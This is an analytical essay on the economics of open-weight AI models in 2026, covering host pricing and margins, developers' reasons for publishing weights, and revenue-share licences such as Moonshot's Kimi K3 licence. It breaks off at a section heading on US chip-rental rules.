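DeepSeek had been one of the cheapest developers, but in August 2026 it raised its prices sharply. At busy times, the price per million output tokens rose from $0.28 to $1.32 for V4-Flash and from $0.87 to $3.96 for V4-Pro. At other times customers paid half the new rates, which was still more than twice the old ones. DeepSeek said it wanted "to allocate resources more reasonably" (Rai, 2026, *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times*).

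The rise partly reversed an earlier discount. *DeepSeek's V4-Pro Discount Is Now the Official Price* (VibecodedThis, 2026) reports that V4-Pro's original list price for output was $3.48, but that DeepSeek had sold it at 75% off since launch and made the discount permanent at the end of May. The new busy-time price was 14% above the original list price, and the off-peak price was 43% below it.

A shortage of computing power is one plausible reason for DeepSeek's price increase, since charging double at busy times encourages customers to wait. Chips were also getting scarcer elsewhere, and Ornn found that customers were renting 90% of available A100s in September, up from 74% in March. Ornn also found that rents had risen by 20%, but that is far too little to explain a fourfold price increase. Semafor's *DeepSeek warns of price increase* (2026) instead links the increase to Chinese companies'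 need to make money, and Rai reported that DeepSeek was raising funds and preparing to sell shares to the public.

DeepSeek could raise its own price for V4 Pro, but it couldn't make other hosts do the same. By 19 November, OpenRouter listed the August version at $0.11 per million input tokens, while DeepSeek had charged $0.435 for uncached input before the rise. The April version was more expensive, at $0.90, but customers could still get V4 Pro from another host at or below DeepSeek's old price. With a closed model, they would have had to pay the increase or change models.

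### What hosts earn

Fireworks AI has published more about its business than most hosts. In July it claimed annualised revenue of more than $1 billion while serving 40 trillion tokens a day (*Announcing our Series D and $1B ARR*). Cloutier and colleagues note that this is twice the volume OpenAI processed through its API at the end of March. Fireworks' revenue works out to about 7 cents per million tokens. This is less than the cost of serving K3 even on a fully used B300, so most of Fireworks' tokens must come from cheaper models or the cache.

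The research company Sacra puts Fireworks' gross margin at about 50% and says Fireworks has told investors it is aiming for 60%. By these figures, Fireworks keeps about 3.5 cents per million tokens after paying for chips and other direct costs. Much of the rest goes to the companies that make, own and power the chips. Nvidia, whose chips most hosts use, also invests in Fireworks.

Fireworks' 50% margin is weak evidence about what hosts earn on standard models, because nearly all of its customers use specialised models and can't simply switch to another host that has the same public weights. The margin also excludes salaries, research and sales costs, so Fireworks may still be losing money.

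Together AI processes about a third as many tokens as Fireworks, by its own count. Little is public about margins at Together, Baseten or the large clouds, but their K3 prices allow a rough estimate. Together, Baseten and Amazon all charged the common price in early November, which comes to $0.58 per million tokens for agent work. At that price, a host that rented chips at $4 an hour and kept them 75% busy would have a gross margin of about 58%. A large cloud company whose own chips cost $2.26 an hour would have a margin of about 76%. These estimates leave out discounts and any payments to Moonshot, and margins would be lower on less busy servers.

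Gateways take a much smaller cut. Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* estimates that OpenRouter's fee of about 5% was bringing in $140 million a year in July. That may be too high, because it implies that customers were spending $2.8 billion a year, while OpenRouter's own token counts and prices imply less than $2 billion a year even in November.

At the gross margin Sacra reports, Fireworks would make a gross profit of about $500 million a year, perhaps enough to train one or two models like K3 if it had no other expenses. Fireworks can offer K3 without paying to train it, while Moonshot has to fund the training from its own sales, its investors or agreements with hosts.

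## Why companies give weights away

Moonshot could have stopped other hosts from selling Kimi K3 by keeping its weights private. A company that has finished a model should publish it if

*G* > *L* + *R*.

*G* is what the company gains by publishing. This can include sales of related products, more users, easier recruitment, a better reputation and government favour. *L* is the income it loses because other hosts can sell the model. *R* is the damage from helping rivals, which can study the model and build on it.

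The cost of training a model doesn't affect whether the company should publish it once it is finished, because the money is already spent. The cost does matter when the company decides whether to train another, so a developer can be right to publish every model it finishes and still run out of money to make more.

### Why a follower gives up less

The developer of the best model can earn a high margin while the model is closed, but loses most of that margin if it releases the weights and other hosts sell the model. A model that is a few months behind already has close substitutes, so its developer can't charge much for it even if it stays closed.

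| Choice | Tokens the developer serves per year | Profit per million tokens | Annual profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader keeps its model closed | 1,000 trillion | $1.00 | $1 billion |
| Leader publishes | 333 trillion | $0.10 | $33 million |
| Follower keeps its model closed | 200 trillion | $0.20 | $40 million |
| Follower publishes | 200 trillion | $0.10 | $20 million |

The leader gives up $967 million a year by publishing, and the follower gives up $20 million. If publishing brought either company $50 million in other benefits, only the follower should do it. *R* is usually smaller for a follower too, because the leading labs have little to learn from a weaker model, although other followers may learn a lot from it.

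A shortage of chips also reduces *L*. Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions shortly before it published K3, so it could not have served some of the customers who bought the model from other hosts.

### Chips and cloud computing

When a product becomes cheaper, people buy more of whatever they use with it. A free model increases demand for the chips that run it, and Nvidia sells those chips. According to 鲍's *英伟达开源战略升级*, Nvidia doesn't need to recover the cost of its Nemotron models by selling tokens, because it can charge for chips, networking and software whenever someone trains, adapts or runs a model.

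Giving weights away could also help Nvidia depend less on a few large buyers. In the quarter to 26 April 2026, three direct customers accounted for 54% of its revenue. Some of these may be distributors or server makers, but the largest final buyers are a few cloud companies and AI labs, several of which are developing their own chips. Amazon says nearly a million of its Trainium 2 chips serve Claude. A chip designed for one company's models is worth its development cost only if that company runs them on a huge scale, so thousands of smaller companies running different models would find it harder to replace Nvidia. *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (Artzi, 2026) makes the same point about Nvidia's support for open models.

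Nvidia's spending on open models would be large for an AI lab but is small relative to Nvidia's revenue. In August, 量子位's *英伟达400亿押注开源，边卖铲子边挖矿* (2026) reported that Nvidia had invested $1 billion in the startup Poolside, was paying another $6 billion for a non-exclusive licence to its system for building models, and hoped to hire more than a hundred of its engineers. Nvidia's revenue was $96.2 billion that quarter, according to GfxSpeak's *Nvidia reports Q2’26–FY’27 earnings*, so the $7 billion was less than a week's revenue. If Nvidia keeps 70 cents of each additional dollar of sales, it would need $10 billion in extra sales to recover that money, or about 2.6% of a year's revenue at that quarter's rate.

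Nvidia publishes more than weights for the same reason. It has released Nemotron's training data, recipes and software, which help other companies build models and so buy chips. In March it also formed the Nemotron Coalition, whose members contribute data and expertise to Nvidia's next models. The original eight members included Mistral, Cursor and Thinking Machines.

Nvidia can't capture all of the benefit of open-weight models, since customers can run them on a competitor's chips. Nvidia also doesn't depend on open models. It has promised up to $105 billion of credit support tied to a single OpenAI campus in Ohio, fifteen times the price of the Poolside deal.

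Amazon gains from Ergo in a similar way, because it rents out computers and makes some of the chips in them. Lambert thinks both companies are trying to turn models into a commodity, a product that many sellers offer at a low price. He reports that Amazon's chief executive told investors that customers are worried about depending on China and want a good open model they can control. If a customer replaces Claude with Ergo on Amazon's cloud, Amazon still sells the computing. Ergo's licence also requires some hosts to share their revenue.

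Amazon and Nvidia cooperate as well as compete. On its *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), Nvidia announced that Amazon would install two million more Nvidia chips and offer Nemotron to cloud customers. But a company that treats models as a way to sell something else can easily lose interest in them. Amazon shut its AGI lab in July, about four months before it released Ergo.

### Advertising, fine-tuning and new markets

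Meta earns most of its money from advertising on its social networks. When Mark Zuckerberg explained in 2024 why Meta published Llama, he wrote that "selling access to AI models isn't our business model" (Jamison and Yu, 2026, *Competing for the Future of AI*). On this account, Meta lost little when other companies hosted Llama, and outside developers' improvements could improve its own products. *Open-Source AI & Open Models Reading List* (Lambert, 2026) recommends Zuckerberg's essay as one of the clearest explanations of the strategy.

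The explanation has weakened since then. In 2025 Meta began offering developers the kind of access that companies usually charge for, through a limited preview of its Llama API, and the licence for Muse Spark Open now requires large sellers to negotiate with Meta. As Meta becomes more interested in selling access to its models, it gives up more by letting others sell it.

Thinking Machines sells fine-tuning. On 5 November it published Inkling 2 Small, which Lambert considered the best American open-weight model until Ergo appeared. Customers can start with the free model, and some will pay the company to adapt it. Fireworks' success with specialised models suggests there is a lot of demand for this. But Fireworks can sell fine-tuning of models that other companies paid to train. Customers can take Thinking Machines' weights to a competitor too, so the company needs to be better than its competitors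 at adapting its own models.

Chinese developers have used open weights to enter foreign markets. An American company may not want to send its data to an unfamiliar Chinese startup, but it can test the published weights itself and then pay an American host to run the model. The developer earns little directly from that customer, but it gains a reputation that helps it sell subscriptions, hire researchers and raise money.

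Support from the Chinese state may also matter. Artzi, a Cornell professor who also works at Google DeepMind, sees a resemblance to China's past subsidies for new industries. He calls the policy only "likely", because outsiders can't fully separate the labs' own decisions from the effects of state support. If the state does pay for part of the work, Chinese labs could keep releasing weights at a loss, but a change of policy could end the releases quickly.

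### Betker's argument that open releases are temporary

Betker (2026), in *Open Weight Durability*, argues that these motives don't yet add up to a lasting business. His argument has five steps:

1. Large models are extremely expensive to train, and the cost is rising.
2. Publishing them doesn't pay for itself at any company that does it.
3. Companies publish anyway because of temporary conditions: too much investment in AI, the lead of OpenAI and Anthropic, the prestige of open models and light regulation.
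4. A company would stop publishing, or publish less, if that became more profitable. If a Chinese lab overtook Claude and GPT, for example, Betker doubts that it would release the weights.
5. Open releases will therefore last only if companies find a way to make them profitable.

Betker thinks the leaders of open labs sincerely believe in open models but would still respond to a large enough financial incentive.

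He also rejects the common explanation that publishing a model pays because outside developers improve the company's technology for free. They did so in the past when they wrote llama.cpp, a program that runs models efficiently on ordinary computers, and developed cheap methods of fine-tuning. But most models are now so similar that the same tools work with all of them, including closed ones, so a company no longer needs to publish its own model to benefit.

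Betker's second step most needs evidence. He says he can "all but guarantee" it but gives no figures. The step is also ambiguous, because token sales may not cover a model's training cost even when the model increases sales of something else by more than that cost. Betker accepts this possibility and names chip companies and paid fine-tuning as the most promising sources of lasting support. His argument therefore applies best to labs whose main product is the model.

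### What Meta, OpenAI and Alibaba did

OpenAI's history fits the argument. It kept GPT-3 closed when it led the field and had a valuable product to sell. In August 2025 it returned to open weights with gpt-oss, but it released GPT-5 as a closed model the same month. This gave OpenAI some of the benefits of publishing without giving up sales of its best product.

Betker says that Meta promoted open weights while it was behind and stopped releasing them when it seemed to be ahead. The first claim is easier to support than the second, because Meta had already lost its lead among open-weight developers when it launched Muse Spark as a closed model. It may have expected the new model to put it ahead, or it may just have wanted to earn money from it. Its later release of Muse Spark Open is consistent with Betker's view that Meta changes its policy when its interests change.

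Alibaba published many smaller Qwen models but sold its largest, such as Qwen3-Max in September 2025, only as a service. It wasn't ahead of OpenAI or Anthropic at the time, but it had a large cloud business through which it could sell access. This suggests a change to Betker's fourth step, that a company can stop publishing once it has enough customers who would pay for a closed version, even if it doesn't lead the world.

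Moonshot is the best counterexample so far. It released the weights of Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro even though they beat most or all closed models on some tests. But as its models improved, it made its licence more restrictive, and it sold access to K3.1 Pro before releasing the weights. A company can keep more of the income from a more valuable model without closing it completely.

None of this shows what a Chinese lab would do with the best model in the world, because no Chinese lab has had one. Nvidia wants Nemotron 4 to be among the best open models but isn't trying to overtake the best closed ones, according to 박 (2026) in *엔비디아, '1조 파라미터' 네모트론4 AI 모델 개발*. If Nvidia did build a leading model, it would have less reason than a lab to keep the weights private, because doing so could reduce its chip sales.

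### An estimate of what openness brings later

Jamison and Yu, two economists at the University of Florida, tried to work out the value of openness from companies' choices. They collected data from Hugging Face on 95 open models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and OpenAI, covering July 2023 to October 2025. They counted how many developers built on each model every month and took its quality score, on a scale from 0 to 1, from Artificial Analysis' index.

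They also gave each model an openness score, the average of six marks for its weights, licence, training data, design, fine-tuning and inference. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B scored 0.92, while DeepSeek R1 scored 0.42. R1 scored lower partly because DeepSeek disclosed less about its training data and few people could fine-tune such a large model.

Their model has two stages. Companies decide how open to make their models, and developers then choose which model to build on. In the estimates, the effect of greater openness on a model's adoption depends on its quality *q*:

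effect of openness = 6.453 − 14.923 × *q*.

Openness strongly increases adoption at the median quality of 0.169, where the effect is about 3.9. The effect falls to zero at a quality of 0.43, below the 0.575 scored by the best model in the data. Jamison and Yu suggest that better models tend to need more expensive hardware, so fewer developers can run and adapt them.

Wider adoption then helps the company build a better successor. Developers publish fine-tuning methods and data, report faults and show which uses are popular. The new model attracts more developers, who help improve the one after it. Jamison and Yu found that an extra hundred developers was associated with an increase of about 0.05 in the next model's quality.

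To compare these benefits with the costs, they assumed that each company had chosen the most profitable level of openness. At that level, the cost of being slightly more open should equal the benefit:

marginal cost = φ × *X*₁ + ν × *X*₂.

*X*₁ is the extra adoption today, and *X*₂ is the expected effect of that adoption on future quality. The values φ and ν are what each is worth to the company. Jamison and Yu estimate that the immediate benefits cover less than half of the immediate costs, and they attribute the rest to later benefits. Alibaba was the only company for which they found a clear immediate benefit, which makes sense given its cloud business.

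The general idea is plausible, but the estimate is weak because Jamison and Yu had no data on costs. They assumed that each additional developer was immediately worth 2.5 units to a company, then calculated the costs that would best explain the companies' choices if only immediate profit mattered. When they put those costs into the full equation, the immediate value of a developer came out at 0.03 units, about one-eightieth of what they had assumed. They could not get a stable answer by repeating the calculation until the two values agreed. Starting from 1 or 5 units changed the size of the results, but most of the estimated benefit still lay in the future.

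The equation also allows for only two kinds of benefit. If Meta published Llama to attract researchers, or a Chinese company published a model to please officials, the calculation could count that motive as a benefit from better future models. The study doesn't include models that companies kept closed, so it better explains how open a published model is than why the company published it at all.

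The later benefits may also be smaller than the headline result suggests. In the data on successive generations, the average model had attracted 24 developers, which corresponds to an improvement of only about 0.012 in the next model's quality. That estimate comes from 62 pairs of models made by a handful of companies. Rivals can also use much of the same feedback. If someone publishes a good method for fine-tuning Qwen, DeepSeek can read it as easily as Alibaba can.

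Betker agrees with Jamison and Yu that immediate income doesn't explain open releases, but they disagree about what does. If Jamison and Yu are right, a company that stops publishing will fall behind as its community shrinks. If Betker is right, the company can close its best model and still use tools and research that others developed for open ones. Betker's account more easily explains why Alibaba has both open and closed models, although Alibaba's smaller open models may still provide some of the feedback.

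### Whether income covers training

The accounts of listed developers roughly show whether open models pay for themselves. Zhipu and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. In its prospectus, Zhipu reported revenue of 312 million yuan for 2024 and research spending of about 2.2 billion yuan, seven times as much. MiniMax reported revenue of $53 million for the first nine months of 2025 and research spending of $180 million, more than three times as much.

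Much of that revenue came from sources other than selling tokens. Zhipu earned most of its money by installing models on customers' own computers, and MiniMax earned most of its from consumer apps. Open weights suited Zhipu's business because its customers paid for installation and support and would have received a copy of the model anyway.

These figures support Betker's claim for 2024 and 2025, but they predate the rapid growth in the use of open-weight models in 2026. They also can't show whether publishing the weights made the losses larger. That would require knowing what each company would have earned if it had kept its weights private. A little-known company with a closed model might have found even fewer customers.

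Moonshot's finances are less clear. At November's rate, customers would spend about $416 million a year on all open-weight models through OpenRouter. Even if Moonshot received all of it and spent nothing on running the models, it could pay for only one or two models as expensive as K3. Moonshot also sells subscriptions and direct access, so its income could be much higher than its share of OpenRouter spending.

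Investors can cover the difference for a while, and DeepSeek was seeking new funds in August even as it raised its prices. Distillation may also reduce the cost of catching up. But open releases then depend on conditions outside the developer's control. Lambert considers it crucial to know whether the new licences that make hosts share revenue are earning developers enough to continue releasing open models.

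### Nvidia after Huang's resignation

Nvidia can afford to support open models without profits from token sales, so a change in its plans would affect the supply of new models more than a change at most labs would. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had publicly supported the strategy, and in July he joined more than twenty companies in calling for the United States to develop both open and closed models.

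On 12 November 2026 Huang resigned amid reports about his private life that raised national-security concerns. Nvidia appointed its finance chief, Colette Kress, as interim chief executive and said it expected no interruption to its product plans. The board voted unanimously to bring Huang back on 23 November. Information from the US government had left the board confident that he posed no security risk, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *‘I can’t wait to get back to work’*. On 22 November President Trump had called for Huang's return. Trump also said that Nvidia should continue its internal investigation into whether it had complied with export controls, according to Orton (2026), in *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*.

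Nothing Nvidia has announced since then suggests that it is withdrawing from open models. On 1 December it said that Nemotron 4 Super, the first model in its new family, would arrive in early 2027 and that cybersecurity companies had joined the Nemotron Coalition. It also announced new open models for robotics, biology and other fields. In August, reports had suggested that Nemotron 4 could appear as early as late autumn, but the final training had not yet begun, which is enough to explain the slight delay.

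According to *Nvidia debuts new AI models at GTC Washington, including Nemotron 4 Super* (Martindale, 2026), Nvidia has another reason to keep releasing free models, because companies that run them on their own machines could provide new demand for its chips. Rental prices for the chips had fallen in Asia after the United States closed routes for smuggling them to China.

Nvidia's spending on open models is harder to determine. The Decoder's *Nvidia steps into the open-source AI gap* reported that the company planned to spend $26 billion on them over five years, citing a financial filing and WIRED interviews with Nvidia executives. But AI Productivity's *Nvidia Commits $26 Billion in Cloud Compute to Build Open-Weight AI Models* quoted the filing as describing cloud contracts for "research and development efforts and DGX Cloud offerings". DGX Cloud is a computing service that Nvidia sells,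 so the $26 billion is probably not for open models alone.

Kress supported this broader reading in August, when she said in remarks published by Jon Peddie Research that Nvidia used its cloud contracts and data-centre leases to design chips and develop self-driving software as well as to build open models. The cloud commitments had grown from about $27 billion in January to $29 billion by August. Both figures predate Huang's resignation, so they can't show whether the company changed its spending afterwards. The best available evidence is that its release plans continued.

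### Public and non-profit funders

Public and non-profit organisations have a reason to publish their models whether or not they are behind competitors. Ai2 publishes its training data and code because it wants other researchers to study and reproduce its models. If it built the best model, keeping it closed would defeat that purpose. Betker's prediction about companies therefore doesn't apply to Ai2.

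These organisations have much smaller budgets than the leading labs. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia committed a combined $152 million to Ai2's work on open models, about half of it from Nvidia. That total might not pay for developing one model like K3. The largest version of Apertus, Switzerland's national model, has 70 billion parameters, a fortieth as many as K3.

Volunteers can't easily make up the difference. Artzi notes that open-source software grew mainly from contributed labour, but training a model also requires a lot of hardware and electricity. A programmer who spends weekends fixing software can't donate the use of a thousand chips for two months.

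Governments could pay for larger models if they decided that depending on foreign or closed ones was too risky. Lambert has campaigned for this in the United States through his ATOM Project, arguing that the country needs to invest in open models to support research and compete with China. At their present scale, public funders can keep producing useful small models and publishing the methods for making them, but they could not pay for a model on the scale of K3.

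## Licences that make hosts pay the developer

In 2026 several developers adopted revenue-share licences to earn money when other companies sell their open-weight models. Most people can still run these models for free, but large hosts must first make a separate agreement with the developer.

### From permissive licences to revenue thresholds

The simplest licences, MIT and Apache 2.0, let anyone use, change and sell a model as long as they keep the licence notice. Both were written for software, but a model also has weights and sometimes training data. The Linux Foundation's OpenMDW licence, from 2025, gives similar permissions for weights, data and code together. Nvidia uses it for 19 models. In August 2026 the foundation asked the Open Source Initiative to approve the licence, but RedMonk reported that the debate had passed 90 messages and that the application might fail over concerns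 about definitions.

Other developers write their own licences with extra conditions. Llama 4's licence requires products that use the model to display "Built with Llama". Under an older MiniMax licence, anyone who uses the model to train another and publishes it must start the new model's name with "MiniMax". Some licences forbid particular uses. Google's terms for early Gemma models let the company restrict use remotely, though this would be hard to do to a copy on someone else's computer.

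Revenue thresholds are the newest condition. The table draws mainly on a summary by Lambert.

| Model | Who needs an agreement or review | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's models, GLM-5.2 | Nobody (MIT) | Keep the notice |
| gpt-oss, Gemma 4 | Nobody (Apache 2.0) | Keep the notice |
| Kimi K3 | Sellers of model access with group revenue above $20 million in 12 months | Very large products must display the model's name |
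| Muse Spark Open | Inference businesses above $20 million | "Built with Muse" label, use restrictions |
| MiniMax M3 | Companies above $20 million a year | Use restrictions |
| GLM-5.3 | Companies above $10 billion need a security review | – |
| Qwen 3.8 Max (2.4 trillion parameters) | Terms restrict commercial use | – |
| Ergo | Some hosts, which must share revenue | Use restrictions |

Not every developer has become stricter. Google moved Gemma to Apache 2.0. *Is the Era of Commercial‑Ready Chinese Open‑Source LLMs Ending?*, from Old Zhang's AI Learning, reports that MiniMax M2.7 required written permission for any commercial use. Its successor, M3, requires permission only above the threshold. Alibaba released a 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.8 Max under Apache 2.0 but kept the restrictive terms for the large one. Treating the two differently makes commercial sense, because hosts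 can charge much more for a large model than for one that customers can run themselves.

In 2025, Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, said of open-weight models, "If I spent billions to build it, I wouldn't give it away." Amazon's choice a year later to publish Ergo but ask some hosts to pay also fits that view.

### The Kimi K3 licence, clause by clause

Moonshot's July 2025 licence for Kimi K2 was the MIT licence plus one branding rule. A product had to display "Kimi K2" prominently if it had more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue. AboutCode still classes the licence as permissive in its catalogue entry, *Moonshot AI Modified MIT 2025*. But the branding rule was ambiguous. In *A new kind of badgeware license?*, posted to the Open Source Initiative's mailing list, Duan (2025) asked whether it would apply to someone who used Kimi only to clean the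 training data for another model.

The K3 licence adds a rule for hosts, which Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, quotes in full. The main terms are:

1. Anyone may use, modify, deploy and sell the model, much as under the MIT licence.
2. A company with a "Model as a Service" business needs a separate agreement if it and its affiliates have total revenue above $20 million over any 12 consecutive months. It must sign "before using the Software or its derivative works for any commercial purpose".
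3. Products above the old branding thresholds must display "Kimi K3".
4. Internal use is exempt from the agreement and branding rules. It means any use that doesn't make the model, its outputs or its capabilities available to third parties.

The revenue test counts sales across the whole corporate group, so a cloud company can't avoid it by putting K3 in a small subsidiary. The host rule also covers fine-tuned versions. The licence doesn't set a price, so each host has to negotiate one with Moonshot.

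A bank with billions in revenue can run K3 to help its staff check contracts without paying Moonshot. If it uses K3 in a customer chatbot, the exemption no longer applies because the outputs reach third parties. The bank probably still wouldn't need an agreement, because offering a chatbot to account holders is not the same as selling access to a model. It would have to display the model's name if the chatbot passed a branding threshold. A letter to a customer that K3 helped write is harder to classify, because under a literal reading it is also an output available to a third party.

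A small host with $8 million in revenue can sell K3 without an agreement. A suitable server rents for about $23,000 a month, so a commenter on Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* page was too pessimistic in arguing that this freedom is worthless because no company below the $20 million threshold could afford the hardware. The most common K3 prices imply an average of 58 cents per million tokens for agent work. At that rate, a host could sell 34 trillion tokens a year before reaching the threshold, enough to keep about 23 servers fully busy. But the threshold also counts the host's income from other models, and a growing host would have to negotiate an agreement just as K3 became important to its business.

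Amazon, Microsoft and Google are far above the threshold, so they need an agreement to sell K3 themselves. Interconnected, a technology blog, calls the threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it.

### Which hosts have signed

Three people told Reuters that Moonshot was negotiating with Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of their revenue from K3 services (*Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Google, Amazon over Kimi K3*, The Jerusalem Post, 26 August). The talks were at an early stage, and the companies hadn't settled how to divide the revenue, what data Moonshot would receive or how it would check the number of tokens sold. Alibaba was seeking similar agreements with large users of its own new open model.

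| Company | What it has done | Known payment terms |
|---|---|---|
| Chinasoft International | Announced a revenue-sharing agreement in July | Split not disclosed |
| Some smaller cloud platforms | Signed similar agreements, according to Reuters' sources | Not disclosed |
| Together AI | Announced a strategic partnership in July | Not disclosed |
| Databricks | Sells Kimi models as its own offering | Not disclosed |
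| Microsoft | Was in talks in August; offers K3 through Fireworks | None announced |
| Amazon | Was in talks in August; sold K3 by early November | None announced |
| Google | Was in talks in August | None announced |

Microsoft's catalogue suggests that the licence has changed how the company sells Kimi. Microsoft manages and sells the older model directly, according to its *Kimi-K2.7-Code* listing, but it offers K3 through Fireworks and labels that service a "Non-Microsoft Product". TechNode's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (2026) explains that Microsoft handles purchasing, identity and billing while Fireworks runs the model. This lets Microsoft's customers use K3 before Microsoft and Moonshot reach their own agreement, although Microsoft may have had other reasons for the arrangement.

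Amazon's position is less clear. AWS's *Moonshot AI* page listed two older Kimi models, which didn't require a host agreement. By early November, Amazon was also selling K3 at Moonshot's prices. If it was following the licence, it must have signed an agreement with Moonshot, but neither company appears to have announced one or disclosed what Amazon pays.

### The effect on prices

When Moonshot published K3's weights, OpenRouter already listed seven hosts, and most charged Moonshot's own prices of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Matching prices are unusual for an open-weight model because hosts have different costs and can normally set their own prices. *Kimi向微软、亚马逊、谷歌要30%分成，开源模型开始“海外收租”了*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, reported the same pattern but found no evidence that Moonshot had set a uniform price.

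A revenue share does raise the lowest price that a host can sustain. If serving a million tokens costs *c* and the host gives the developer a fraction *r* of its revenue, it breaks even at a price of

*p* = *c* / (1 − *r*).

A host that rents its chips and keeps them 75% busy pays about 24 cents per million tokens to serve K3. If it also has to give the developer 30% of its revenue, its break-even price rises to 34 cents. That is still well below the 58 cents that hosts charged, so the payment alone can't explain why they charged the same price.

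The agreements might contain unpublished price terms, but hosts also had ordinary reasons to copy Moonshot's prices in July. Demand for K3 exceeded the supply of chips, and the first software for running it was slow, so hosts had less room to offer discounts.

The licence hasn't prevented hosts from competing on price. By November, fewer than a third of K3's hosts still charged the common price. The cheapest charged 22 cents per million tokens. If it gave Moonshot 30% of that, it would keep about 15 cents, less than the 18 cents it would cost to serve K3 on fully used rented chips. That host may be too small to need an agreement, or it may have negotiated a lower share, have cheaper chips or be selling at a loss.

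The licence also cannot protect K3 from other models, because customers can switch if K3's hosts keep their prices high. Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro in October at $2 for input and $10 for output, a third less than K3. Willison noted that these prices matched those of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol.

### What a 30% share would bring in

At the common price, 30% of revenue is about 17 cents per million tokens. The table shows what Moonshot would receive if hosts with an agreement served all of a given volume.

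| K3 tokens sold by other hosts per week | Hosts' annual revenue | Moonshot's 10% share | Moonshot's 30% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | $30 million | $3 million | $9 million |
| 10 trillion | $302 million | $30 million | $90 million |
| 33 trillion | $995 million | $100 million | $299 million |

If K3 cost $300 million to train, hosts would have to sell about 33 trillion tokens a week for a 30% share of what they earn from it to repay that cost in a year. They would earn almost $1 billion from K3 that year, about as much as Fireworks earns from all its models. The volume is a sixth of the weekly open-weight tokens on OpenRouter in late November, but most of those tokens cost much less than K3's. Ten trillion tokens a week is more plausible and would repay the training cost in just over three years.

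Customers will want a better model in less than three years. Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro three months after K3, and at ten trillion tokens a week it would have received about $23 million in those three months. K3.1 Pro may have been cheaper to develop than K3, since its Hugging Face page lists the same 2.8 trillion parameters, but its lower prices would cut the income from each token by about a third.

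Even so, the payments could affect whether Moonshot publishes its weights. If Moonshot rented chips on the same terms as other hosts, it would keep about 34 cents per million tokens by serving K3 itself. When a customer moves to a host that pays 30%, Moonshot still receives half as much and doesn't have to find the chips. Moonshot also has reason not to close its models completely. According to Interconnected, its first Kimi model was closed and attracted so little interest that the company switched to open weights.

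A revenue share can therefore pay for part of a model's development, but at plausible volumes it doesn't replace investors' money or Moonshot's own sales. Newsquawk's *Moonshot AI is said to be asking partners for revenue share* predicted that hosts would resist a 30% share, bargain for less or use other models, any of which would reduce the income further.

### Can Moonshot enforce the licence?

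Copyright may not protect weights. RedMonk notes that courts haven't settled the question, and that licences based on copyright would be useless if weights aren't protected. Moonshot could argue that a host accepted a contract by downloading the model, but this would be harder to argue if the host got its copy from someone else.

Breaches can also be difficult to detect. Moonshot doesn't see the tokens that other hosts process, so it needs audits or honest reports. A company can fine-tune a model and sell it under a new name. Outsiders discovered only in March 2026 that Composer 2, from the coding company Cursor, was based on a Kimi model. Lambert says branding rules "largely have never stuck".

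Large hosts still have reasons to comply. Their lawyers will usually prefer a negotiated fee to an uncertain lawsuit, and a host that cooperates can be ready to sell the next model as soon as it appears. Together AI's partnership covers Moonshot's future open-weight models, and the host Modal worked with Moonshot to support K3 from the day it was released. Because customers move to new models quickly, losing early access may cost a host more than any damages Moonshot could win in court.

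The agreements can also make a model less open for customers. Databricks describes Kimi as "proprietary" and forbids customers to use the models or their outputs to build competing AI systems, whereas someone who downloads K3 gets a broad right to modify it. Critics on K3's download page called it a "licensable model" rather than an open one, but another user thought it fair for Moonshot to charge large companies that profit from its work. This dispute makes little difference to a hospital or bank that runs K3 internally.

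### What happened with MongoDB and Elastic

Companies that gave away database software faced the same problem when cloud companies sold it. In October 2018 MongoDB adopted a licence requiring anyone who sold its database as a service to publish the code for the whole service, including tools for monitoring and backup. Three months later Amazon launched DocumentDB, which accepted many of MongoDB's commands but didn't use its code. Alibaba's cloud business instead made an agreement with MongoDB in 2019. MongoDB's annual revenue grew from under $300 million around the time of the licence change to about $2 billion in the year to January 2025, mostly from its own cloud service.

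Elastic changed the licence of its search software, Elasticsearch, in early 2021. Amazon took the last version under the old licence and developed it into a competitor, OpenSearch, which it later transferred to the Linux Foundation. Elastic added an open-source licence again in 2024, but by then OpenSearch was well established.

These cases show that a company can adopt a restrictive licence and survive, but they don't prove that the licence caused MongoDB's growth. Moonshot's position is stronger in one way, because a cloud company would have to pay for a lot of training, as well as programmers, to turn K2 into a rival to K3. But MongoDB's customers had data and applications that depended on its database, whereas a gateway customer can replace K3 by changing a line of code. A cloud company that dislikes Moonshot's terms can offer DeepSeek under the MIT licence or, like Amazon, publish its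 own model. MongoDB also made most of its money by running its own service, and Moonshot can't expand its equivalent without more chips.

### Contracts that a government can block

Selling K3 under a contract also exposes Moonshot to US law. By contrast, a host can download an MIT-licensed model and sell access to it without dealing with the developer. Peter Harrell, an export-control expert and former Biden administration official, has argued that courts might not let the government prohibit this, because the download could count as an exempt transfer of information.

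A paid agreement is much more clearly a business transaction. Interconnected points out that the Commerce Department could try to block it under a rule on technology deals with foreign adversaries, or the government could put Moonshot on a sanctions list. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already said in July that he might add the company to a trade blacklist.

If the government barred these agreements, hosts above the $20 million threshold could not lawfully meet the licence's terms. They would still have the weights, but they would have to stop selling K3 or ignore the licence. Smaller hosts could still sell K3 under the licence, and banks could still run it internally, unless the government restricted those uses too.

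## Chips, distillation and restrictions on Chinese models

If the US government blocked Moonshot's contracts with hosts, the company would earn less from models it had already finished. Limits on chips and distillation could delay its next models. A few Chinese labs, mainly Moonshot, Zhipu, DeepSeek, Alibaba and MiniMax, build most of the leading open-weight models, so delays at these labs would affect the whole market.

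### The US rule on renting chips abroad

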